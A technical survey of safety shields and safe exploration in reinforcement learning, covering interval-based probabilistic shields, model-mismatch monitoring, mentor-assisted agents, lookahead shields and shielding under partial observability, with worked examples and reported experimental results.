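Engineers often have no simulator, only a log of what an earlier controller did. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such a log. They assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. From the log, they estimate an interval for each transition's probability, then use these intervals to calculate each action's worst-case risk. The shield allows an action if this risk is below a threshold θ.

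Their intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the same margin above and below every estimate:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where δ is the permitted error for that transition. With 1,000 clean trials and δ = 0.05, the upper limit is 4.3%, compared with 0.37% for the Clopper-Pearson interval. Over 20 uses, this raises the worst-case risk from 7% to 58%. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter methods exist. For rare failures, the choice of method can matter more than a tenfold increase in data.

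An action that the earlier controller seldom took has a very wide interval, so the shield usually blocks it if it could lead anywhere dangerous. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any others almost as safe, but the guarantee no longer covers that state. Like other threshold shields, this one doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that change a known policy only where the data are plentiful. These methods assume that the old policy is safe, which the log doesn't prove, so the shield also removes unsafe actions from the old policy. They tested the combination in four environments, including a version of Pac-Man with 118,000 states, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times with newly collected data. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally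 earned more reward than the unshielded ones, and the gap mostly closed as the datasets grew. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

The logs came from controllers that chose actions at random at least half the time. The method makes the new policy safer without adding any accidents, but it relies on accidents that happened while the earlier controllers were collecting the data.

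### Exact, model-based and model-free shielding in one framework

*RECREG* runs the same shield with three levels of knowledge about the transition model, which makes it easy to see what is lost when knowledge is missing. The agent learns two policies, one for the task and a backup for minimising the probability of catastrophe. At each step, the shield executes the task action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup stays below that step's limit. The limits over a whole run add up to the total permitted risk. The backup doesn't need to be the safest possible policy, as long as it is safe enough from every starting state.

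In the exact mode, the agent knows the transition probabilities and the limit holds from the first step. The paper compares this mode, which limits risk at each step, with the risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues on four tasks. Per-step limits are cruder in theory because they don't allow unused risk to be moved to where it would be most valuable. But agents with per-step limits earned more on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs, apparently because agents with the risk-budget shield didn't learn to divide their risk well. Both shields kept to the limits, apart from small deviations that the paper attributes to sampling error.

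In the model-based mode, the agent counts transitions and checks each action against its estimated model. The guarantee begins once the agent has tried every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

times, up to a constant factor. Here H is the number of steps within which danger must show, ε′ the tolerated error in the risk, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted chance of error. For a grid with 225 states and five actions, H = 20, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is roughly nine billion trials of each action. Such worst-case bounds are very loose, and the agents in the experiments did well with far fewer. But until the agent reaches that number, its safety rests on those experiments and the theorem says nothing.

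In the model-free mode, the agent learns the risk of each action directly. The proof guarantees only that the agent's safety check eventually becomes correct, so the check may be wrong before then. The proof also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with a shield's purpose of preventing some of those trials.

On the small test problems, both modes that the paper evaluated nearly always reached the required safety level by the end of training, and the exceptions were mostly in the larger environments. A version with neural networks played Seaquest under a rule that also forbids being hit, a danger the original Seaquest shield left out. It earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and broke the rule only rarely. Heck and colleagues likewise say of their own shields that a learned model supports a proof of safety only if the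 model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

### When the model is wrong or the environment changes

None of these guarantees applies when the real environment differs from the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* calls an environment "compatible" with a shield if the environment meets all the shield's assumptions.

An environment can stop being compatible with the shield's model even if the software does not change. If a heavy load adds a quarter to the braking car's mass, the car decelerates at only 4 m/s² instead of 5 and needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A shield that still assumes 5 m/s² starts braking 40 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at about 9 m/s.

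*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) varied a vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration while leaving its shield unchanged. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Correcting the shield's parameters removed the collisions at every setting tested. The corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. When they were strong, it gave the agent more freedom than before, so the vehicle reached its goal more often. Retraining the agent as well made little difference except when the vehicle could accelerate harder. This simplifies maintenance, because updating a few shield parameters is much easier than retraining an agent, but someone must first notice and measure the change in the vehicle.

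A new policy can also make old data misleading. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a change in the environment. A new policy visits different states, so overall averages from the old data no longer apply, but the probability of each sensor reading in a given state stays the same. The same reasoning applies to transitions, so intervals estimated separately for each state and action remain valid under a new policy, though they may be wide in states the old policy rarely visited. If the environment changes, for example because the brakes wear out, the intervals are wrong.

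### Detecting a mismatch

One way to check the model is to compare each observed transition with it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor can discard a bad control decision before it reaches the motors, but can detect a wrong model only from physical effects that have already happened, so a fallback may come too late.

Strictly checking that the environment matches the model can also be impractical. Fulton and Platzer's scheme applies its safety rule only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) tried this scheme on a simulated car, but the simulator differed from the model used in the proof almost everywhere, so the strict check would have switched the shield off in most states. The paper instead tested only whether the car was still inside the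 safe region. This looser check kept the shield running but did not test whether the rest of the model was right.

When outcomes are random, one surprising transition is only weak evidence that the model is wrong, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) do this by betting against the model. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it sets a payoff for every possible next state, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurred. The expected payoff must be at most 1 for every probability in the model's intervals. If the model is right, the wealth therefore tends not to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, if the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the chance of a false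 alarm is at most 5% when the model is right, however long the system runs.

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. In reality a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. For a move to the right, the monitor can bet on success with a payoff of 1.1, against 0.4 for failure. This is fair, because even at the highest success rate in the interval the expected payoff is

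0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

At the true rate, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per move, so the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right.

That bet works because it combines evidence from every cell, whereas a monitor that tests each cell separately has to wait until the agent has visited one cell many times. Kurečka and colleagues let the monitor combine evidence using features the designer chooses, such as the agent's position. Across 925 tests in 23 environments, their monitor generally raised the alarm sooner than earlier monitors, and well-chosen features greatly reduced the number of mismatches it missed.

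A monitor can check the transition model only against what happens when the agent acts. Weak brakes affect ordinary driving, so a monitor has a good chance of detecting them well before an emergency. But if a steel plate hides a shaft, the robot observes nothing unusual until it falls. The monitor also gets no evidence about the model's predictions for actions that the shield blocks, because the agent never takes them.

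### Where data on dangerous actions can come from

The interval method requires knowledge of what happens after dangerous actions, or at least of how often the safer ones fail. Simulators and old logs can supply this, with the weaknesses described above, and so can tests in harmless places. For example, engineers can learn how often oily brakes fail by spilling oil in the middle of the platform, away from the drop, and braking there a thousand times. The result applies at the edge only if the brakes work the same way in both places. That assumption is also prior knowledge, but it is usually much easier to justify than a failure rate.

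A human supervisor can provide knowledge that would be too dangerous for the agent to gain by trial and error. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the agent can ask a mentor what to do at any step, and it asks when the current state is unlike those it knows. They assume that what the agent knows about one state also applies to similar states, but less reliably the more the states differ. Under standard assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the fraction of steps on which it asks falls to zero, even if some errors are irreversible and nobody ever resets the agent. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' paper also leaves exploration to a mentor, asks more often when it expects to learn more, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

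These results don't contradict the argument about the two buildings, because the mentor supplies the missing knowledge. If the mentor has never seen the plate either, asking doesn't help. Learning this way can also be extremely slow. For states described by n numbers, the bound of Plaut and colleagues allows the total shortfall to grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Under this bound, halving the average shortfall takes 64 times as many steps when n is two and about 16,000 times as many when n is six.

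*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act and receive a reward of zero. If every situation it meets is far from all those it knows, it cannot safely learn where acting would earn a positive reward, and no algorithm can reduce its average shortfall to zero. Plaut's algorithm therefore experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice means close to familiar situations.

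## Strict avoidance and the need to explore

A robot carries crates across a channel, one per trip. It earns 40 points for each crate and loses 1 point for each step. A trip takes 10 steps over a footbridge and 30 steps around the channel, so the robot earns 30 points per trip by the bridge and 10 by the detour. The bridge is sound, but the engineers know only that it fails on at most 2% of trips. The shield's limit is 1%, so it blocks the bridge. The engineers would need 299 bridge trips without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but the shield prevents the robot from making any. After 1,000 trips, the robot has earned 10,000 points instead of 30,000, and the engineers' upper bound on the failure rate is still 2%.

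A strict shield can have three drawbacks here. If the bridge fails on 2% of trips, the robot gives up about 20 points per trip to stay within the safety limit. If the bridge is sound, the robot gives up the same 20 points because its model is vague, and gains no safety. In both cases, the robot never collects the data that would tell the two cases apart. Engineers can reduce the loss caused by the safety rule only by accepting more risk. Better data would fix a vague model, but the shield blocks the most direct way to collect them.

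Switching the shield off for the tests is a poor solution because, if the bridge did fail on 2% of trips, 299 test trips would almost certainly include a fall.

### What a limit of zero costs

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the drawback of strict avoidance in a windy version of its delivery-drone demonstration. Each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. Each shield computes the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps and blocks any action whose risk exceeds its threshold, which is 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

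With a limit of 0, the drone learned to fly around a building, and this longer route lowered its final reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings. The unshielded drone took the shortest and narrowest path, slightly closer to the walls. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training, but the agents allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than those with a limit of 0 or no shield.

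A shield only removes options, so the best policy without a shield earns at least as much as the best policy with one. The unshielded agents earned less because they had not found the best unshielded policy. More training could close that gap, but it cannot recover the reward lost at a limit of 0. A crash that requires two gusts in a row has a probability of only 0.25%, but a limit of 0 rules out any action that risks it, just as if the crash were certain.

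Tightening the limit had little effect on reward in the lava tests of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. On tilted tiles, the agent slips north or south with a probability of 10%. It gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. Two slips in a row have a probability of 1% and three have 0.1%, so moving the limit from 0.01 to 0.001 should keep the agent roughly one tile further from the lava. Over five runs per setting, agents with either limit earned a high reward early in training and rarely touched the lava. The effect of a tighter limit depends on the map. An extra tile of distance barely lengthens a route through open space, but it forces a long detour if it closes the only gap between two buildings.

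### Faster or slower learning

Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends more of its training in states that a good policy would visit. This helps most when rewards are rare and an agent acting at random usually crashes before reaching one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also describes how shields can hinder learning, since unsafe experience can help an agent generalise and a restrictive shield can keep it from discovering the best policy. The risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for example, slowed learning in lava grids.

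Most published comparisons favour shields, but many of them use small grids where avoiding the hazard is the hard part of the task and engineers supply a correct model. They also count training episodes but not the time spent building that model. The results are less favourable when the agent also has to learn the model, because a shield that blocks an action prevents the agent from collecting data about it.

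### Enlarging the safe region from inside

An agent can partly make up for a vague model without taking unsafe risks. It starts in a small region that the engineers know to be safe, tests actions there, and infers from the results which nearby actions are also safe. Before each move, it checks that it can return to the safe region. The inference requires an assumption about how tested actions relate to untested ones, because no learner can certify an action as safe without some prior knowledge about it.

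Suppose the bridge has wooden planks, the robot weighs 100 kg, and the engineers know that neighbouring planks differ in strength by at most 20 kg. The robot can measure the strength of the plank it stands on. If the first plank holds 130 kg, the next must hold at least 110 kg, so the robot may step onto it. The plank after that might hold only 90 kg, so the robot can't go there yet. If the second plank turns out to hold 125 kg, the third must hold at least 105 kg, and the robot can move on.

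A few measurements can replace hundreds of test trips because the method assumes that neighbouring planks hold similar weights. If one plank has rotted through while its neighbours are sound, the assumption is false and the robot falls. The robot can also turn back too early, because if the third plank holds 115 kg, the fourth might hold only 95 kg. It then turns back even if the fourth would have held 130 kg.

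### Keeping a way back

A state can be harmless in itself but still trap the agent, as a valley with no lift traps a skier. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return. This definition drops the usual assumption that every mistake is reversible. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot get back to its starting point under any policy.

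Their condition concerns an agent that explores until someone recalls it at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

probability of getting home after the recall ≥ δ.

The probability covers the randomness of the run, the time of the recall and the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler conditions fail:

- **Forbidding certain states or actions.** A policy that takes a risky action once may be acceptable while one that keeps repeating it is not, so a fixed list of forbidden actions can't separate them.
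- **Requiring that a way back exists.** If one of two tunnels leads home and the other is a trap, a way back certainly exists. But a robot that can't tell the tunnels apart has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly.
- **Planning with average probabilities.** Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The average model contains a door that opens on half of all attempts, so it predicts that the robot will get out if it keeps trying.

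Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. Their method plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. It never overestimates the chance of getting home, but it can rule out some safe policies. In one of their small grids, it estimated twice the true probability of failure.

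They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The score is the reduction in uncertainty (entropy) about the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
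| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement to be able to get back learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring certainty that it could get back made exploration impossible. Between these extremes, the rover learned more when it was allowed more risk. A version that planned with average probabilities and no penalty did as badly as the unconstrained rover, even when the required probability of getting back was 0.98.

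The guarantee depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which here came from satellite height maps. If these beliefs understate how steep the craters are, the true chance of return may be much lower than the calculated 98%.

### Inferring safety from nearby states

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine a way back with the kind of reasoning used for the planks. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that every state has an unknown safety score, which must stay above a threshold h. It also assumes that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Noisy measurements give a lower confidence bound l(s′) for each state s′ in the current safe region. A new state s counts as safe if, for some such s′,

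l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

The agent may visit a state s only if s passes the safety test and the agent can reach s from the safe region and return there through states that also pass. Among these states, the algorithm finds those where a favorable measurement would certify new states as safe, and sends the agent to the most uncertain of them.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to the chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that moves are deterministic and that the agent knows where each one leads, so only the safety of the destinations is uncertain. It also assumes a correct bound on how irregular the safety score can be. The method as it stands doesn't cover the oily loading platform, because braking there has a random outcome.

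Their Mars test used a smaller area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater and a hill. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. Every simpler version failed in its own way:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No check for a way back | Soon got stuck |
| No check of the slope | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
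| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe move |
| No preference for measurements that enlarge the region | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, because the proven ones made the rover too cautious. The narrower intervals are meant to keep each iteration safe, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's work, but they don't limit the total risk of the mission. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and useful exploration. The test therefore shows that the method can work with these settings, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to them.

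### A safe padding that grows with experience

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, compare a learning agent to a novice helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands, and gradually hovers for longer. They call the set of states and actions that the agent may currently explore its *safe padding*. The agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, and it starts with a rough belief about how its own moves work. At each step:

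1. The agent estimates, for every action, the probability of entering an unsafe state within H steps if its later actions are the worst possible.
2. It discards every action whose estimate reaches a critical threshold.
3. In an unfamiliar state, it may take only the safest remaining action. As it visits the state more often, it may choose from more of them.
4. It records the outcome, corrects its belief about its moves, and gradually reduces H in that state to one.

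This expansion is safe only if the agent's belief about its own moves becomes accurate enough before a mistake could cause harm, and if no danger lies beyond what it can observe. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the learning converges, but not that the agent avoids every unsafe state while learning. Reducing the lookahead H to one is also risky for systems with momentum, because the agent detects danger too late to avoid it.

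In their main test, a robot had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe cells on a slippery grid, where 15% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. The robot's initial model treated every move as certain to succeed. Without the padding, learning took 500 episodes, 36% of which ended in an unsafe cell. The padding cut learning to 170 episodes, and no episode ended in an unsafe cell. However, Hasanbeig and colleagues chose the critical threshold of 0.82 to suit this grid, and they advise a more conservative value when the environment is unknown.

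In a difficult version of Pac-Man, the padding reduced the share of failed episodes from 53% to 11%. The paper also reports that the agent without padding needed 80,000 episodes to get its first win, which is hard to reconcile with that agent's reported 47% success rate over 20,000 episodes. Even an 11% failure rate would be unacceptable if a failure destroyed the robot.

### Sharing data between states in a linear MDP

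Distance is only one way to connect tested and untested actions. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use a list of known features instead. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) · ν₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) · ν_d(s′).

The engineers know the features φ, and the agent estimates the functions ν from data. Actions with similar features have similar outcomes, so when the agent tries one, it also learns about the others.

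If every state-action pair has its own feature, this reduces to counting trials of each pair. The uncertainty term after n trials is 1/√(n + 1), so it falls to 0.1 after 99 trials. But if braking on oil has the same features everywhere on the platform, 99 trials in the middle also reduce the term to 0.1 at the edge. If the features omit something that makes the edge different, the estimate there will be wrong even though the uncertainty term is small.

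The method looks for a set of states where, from every state, some policy keeps the agent inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It starts with a candidate set and works backwards through the N steps, cautiously estimating the probability of staying inside from each state. It removes every state whose estimate is too low, then repeats the process until the set stops changing. More data make the estimates less cautious, so more states can remain. The method needs an initial safe set but no emergency action or reset.

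The proof applies to a set fixed in advance, with separate data for each of the N steps. A shield that keeps growing uses the same data both to choose its set and to certify it, so the stated confidence level no longer holds. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore present the repeated updates as a practical procedure that still needs a further argument to guarantee it.

### Exploring beyond the current shield

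*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, deliberately allows some exploration outside the shield. A cautious shield blocks both actions that the data show to be risky and actions with too few data to judge, so parts of the environment can remain unexplored forever. The agent knows which transitions are possible and estimates their probabilities as it learns. By default, the program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

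The paper's remedy is to ignore the shield on a random 5% of steps and let the agent pick from all actions, including blocked ones. In a comparison where random choices also had to obey the shield, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had allowed one route. That route was good enough in some environments, but the agent missed better routes in two tasks, one with an ant that must get around a predator and the other with a vehicle that visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

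Unshielded steps remove any strict guarantee during training. On the dry platform, with five free cells ahead at speed 3, two of the robot's three actions lead to a fall. If the robot picks at random on 5% of its visits to that state, it makes a fatal choice about 33 times in 1,000 visits. In most of the paper's five environments, agents whose shield used the learned model broke the safety rule during training about as often as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. This is a good result for the learned model, but it doesn't show how many of the violations came from unshielded steps.

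In the gravity task, the finished policy scored 30.4 points without a shield but was unsafe in 99% of episodes. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it scored 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, it scored 8.3 and was unsafe in about 4%. The safety limit therefore lowered the score by about 10 points, and having to learn the probabilities lowered it by nearly 12 more.

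Looking fewer steps ahead recovers reward at the expense of safety. These are the results for the adaptive shield on the same task, averaged over 100 repetitions:

| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 (default) | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

An optimistic shield is another way to encourage exploration. If an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Cautious shields didn't always produce safer policies. In an aircraft task, the cautious shield kept the agent on the first route it had explored, because the data made that route look safer than unexplored alternatives. The finished policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%.

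For future work, the paper suggests starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later. That may suit tasks where violations cause serious but recoverable damage. It is the wrong order when the harm is irreversible, because the agent would take the greatest risks when its model was least accurate.

### Why guaranteed optimality requires every risk

An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will eventually find out whether the bridge is sound. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, it will also end up destroyed or incapacitated, unless some course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. The proof has four steps:

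1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although the opportunity keeps returning.
2. There is another computable environment that looks identical so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try.
3. The agent never makes that try, so it remains far from optimal in the other environment. This contradicts the guarantee.
4. The agent must therefore try everything again and again. If some course of action destroys it with at least a fixed probability each time, and the opportunity keeps returning, destruction eventually becomes certain.

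One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. Because he never tested the idea, he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful, and no amount of caution can settle such a question.

An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which acts on the probabilities it assigns to different environments. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first but may start to give 1 forever at some unknown time. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it ever will is below 1%, and the agent does better to stop trying it. The agent may be wrong about the action, but Cohen and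 colleagues consider stopping reasonable given their theorem.

Similarly, a shielded agent can become optimal among the policies that the shield allows, but not in every environment that might exist. The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment beforehand, so its conclusion is weaker when the agent has reliable prior knowledge. The theorem gives no estimate of how long destruction would take.

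### Asking for help

Pure trial and error works only if no mistake is catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore argues that high-stakes AI systems should have a designated supervisor they can ask for help.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which can hand control to a mentor. Before each step, it estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor for various lengths of time, and uses these estimates to decide whether to hand over. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has a limited amount to learn and the probability of handing over falls towards zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the agents that try everything.

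A mentor can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions, which interferes less with an agent that is already doing well. Cohen and colleagues prefer this arrangement if the mentor can recognise every danger in time. But they think a mentor in a complex environment may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. Learning from what the mentor does can still protect the agent in such cases.

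Mentee is guaranteed only to match its mentor eventually, so if the mentor always takes the detour, Mentee can meet the guarantee without ever using the bridge. The mentor must be trustworthy, though not necessarily an expert, because Mentee hands over control when it is most uncertain. Otherwise, Mentee acts on its own beliefs, which can still cause harm if they are mistaken.

The mentor method of Plaut and colleagues uses the same kind of inference as the plank example, and its guarantee covers infinitely many states. They suggest that theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can achieve both high reward and self-sufficiency in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. Asking a mentor also helps when the robot can't infer safety from nearby states. If it can't certify the fourth plank from the third, a mentor who knows the fourth is sound can tell it to continue.

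## Large state spaces, hidden states and several agents

Most of the shields described so far go through a list of states in advance and look up the current state at every step. A warehouse with dozens of robots has too many states to list, and a car that steers by camera can only estimate which state it is in.

### Dropping features that do not affect safety

Every feature in the state multiplies the size of the model. Suppose two delivery drones share a 20 × 20 grid, and the state also records one drone's delivery address and the air temperature, which can take 50 values. The model then has

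400 × 400 × 400 × 50 = 3.2 billion states.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the goal position and the temperature as examples of features that a shield can ignore. Removing them reduces the number of states by a factor of 20,000, to 400 × 400 = 160,000. The learner still needs the goal position, but the shield can ignore it, just as it can ignore the coins in the Pac-Man maze.

Engineers can drop a feature only if it doesn't affect how the others can change. If cold weather drains the battery faster and the rule forbids running out of power, the temperature has to stay in the model, or the safety abstraction has to assume the coldest possible day. The overview reports that shields can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

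### Looking ahead during operation

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids building the full model by computing the shield for each decision shortly before the agent needs it. For example, while a robot travels down a corridor with no decisions to make, the program computes the shield for the next junction. It works out where the robot and everything moving around it could be on arrival, then looks a fixed number of steps further to calculate the risk of each exit. It blocks exits that are too risky compared with the safest one.

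One shield was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake that collides loses. The shield used a probabilistic model of the opponent's turns. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and at close to 30 steps the slowest computations took minutes. An earlier shield for a similar game looked only ten steps ahead and took about six hours to compute in advance. With a 15-step lookahead, the shielded agent never lost through a collision. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an unshielded agent.

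A short lookahead can miss a danger that builds up slowly. Suppose a drone leaves its only charging station with enough power for 40 steps and flies in a straight line, one cell per step. It can return from at most 20 cells out. A ten-step lookahead detects no crash until the battery has ten steps left, when the drone is already 30 cells out. With a 20-step lookahead, the shield would have stopped the drone in time, but a drone with twice the battery would need a 40-step lookahead.

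Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call a state "stuck" if the shield allows no action there, and show that a shield with a fixed lookahead can lead the agent into one. They also prove a limit on the total risk under a threshold shield. If every allowed action has a risk of at most λ, the probability of catastrophe over n steps is at most

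1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

The length of the lookahead doesn't appear in the formula, although a longer one can help in some systems. But the proof assumes that the agent never gets stuck, and the drone can get stuck because its lookahead is short.

### Shielding only where a network may fail

Some shields are quick to compute but slow to run at every step. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 neural networks to steer a particle past obstacles and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a network with that record could still collide in up to about 3% of trials. A verification program found inputs that made each of the five choose an unsafe action, and in a further test their collision rates were between 0.2% and 0.6%. A shield prevented all of these collisions. It changed at most 11%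 of the actions, but episodes with the shield took 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

Their remedy is to find out in advance where the network doesn't need a shield:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and marks those where it finds no unsafe action.
2. A verification program tries to prove that the network is safe throughout each marked region.
3. A clustering program merges the remaining regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones, so that the controller can quickly check whether an input lies in one of them.
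4. The shield runs only in these merged regions.

Merging can add safe inputs to the unsafe regions, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The shield was now active 29% to 45% of the time, and episodes took 13 to 22 times as much computing time as without a shield. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network.

Each proof applies to one fixed set of network weights. Training constantly changes the weights, so the method suits trained policies better than agents that are still learning. In a second test, on robot navigation without a map, Corsi and colleagues skipped verification to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

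### Rules about numbers

Ordinary LTL builds its rules from statements that are either true or false, so engineers have to divide a numerical variable into ranges by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, compute shields for rules that compare numbers directly. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. The rule is

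G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)).

Suppose x was 5 at the last step and is 10 now. The left half of the rule requires y to be above 9, and the right half requires it to be at most 10. If the controller proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10, the only whole number that satisfies both. If y could be any real number, 9.5 would also be safe.

The method replaces each numerical comparison in a rule with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula describing which combinations of these variables are possible. The result is an ordinary LTL rule, for which existing algorithms can compute a shield. During operation, a solver converts the shield's true-or-false output back into a number, and engineers can have it choose the number closest to the controller's proposed value. On 13 test rules, this step took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for an earlier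 method. Engineers can speed up the translation by leaving out some of the environment's possible moves. The shield still prevents every violation, but it also blocks some safe outputs.

### When different states look the same

A robot stands between two identical doors. A shaft is behind the right door in state A and behind the left door in state B. The robot has a lamp that shows which state it is in.

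| Action | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | safe | fatal |
| Go right | fatal | safe |
| Use the lamp | safe | safe |

If the shield assumes state A because it is more likely, it allows the left door, and the robot dies whenever the assumption is wrong. To guarantee safety, the shield must allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the robot's observations. At first, it allows only using the lamp. Once the lamp has ruled out one state, the shield allows the door that is safe in the other.

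Without the lamp, a robot that had to choose a door at once would have no safe action. States A and B are each safe if the robot knows which one it is in, but the set {A, B} is dangerous. The backward computation therefore has to work with sets of states. After an action and an observation, the new set contains every state that is reachable from the old set by that action and consistent with the observation. Engineers need to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

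The standard model for problems with hidden states is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. A POMDP with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states, which is about 137 billion for 37 states. In practice, few of these sets usually matter. In their 2022 experiments, Carr and colleagues computed a shield for a 37-state maze in 2 seconds and for a 5,976-state task in 167 seconds.

Their shields prevented all violations during training and made some tasks much easier. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47. Telling an unshielded agent which states it might be in helped it learn but did not make it safe. The shield made little difference in a task where the agent had to get past a faster robot to a door. Random actions succeeded in about 1% of attempts without a shield and only 8% with one, because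 a shield doesn't steer the agent towards its goal. In one run of this task, the shield blocked two directions and the agent scanned the whole grid instead, much like the robot with the lamp.

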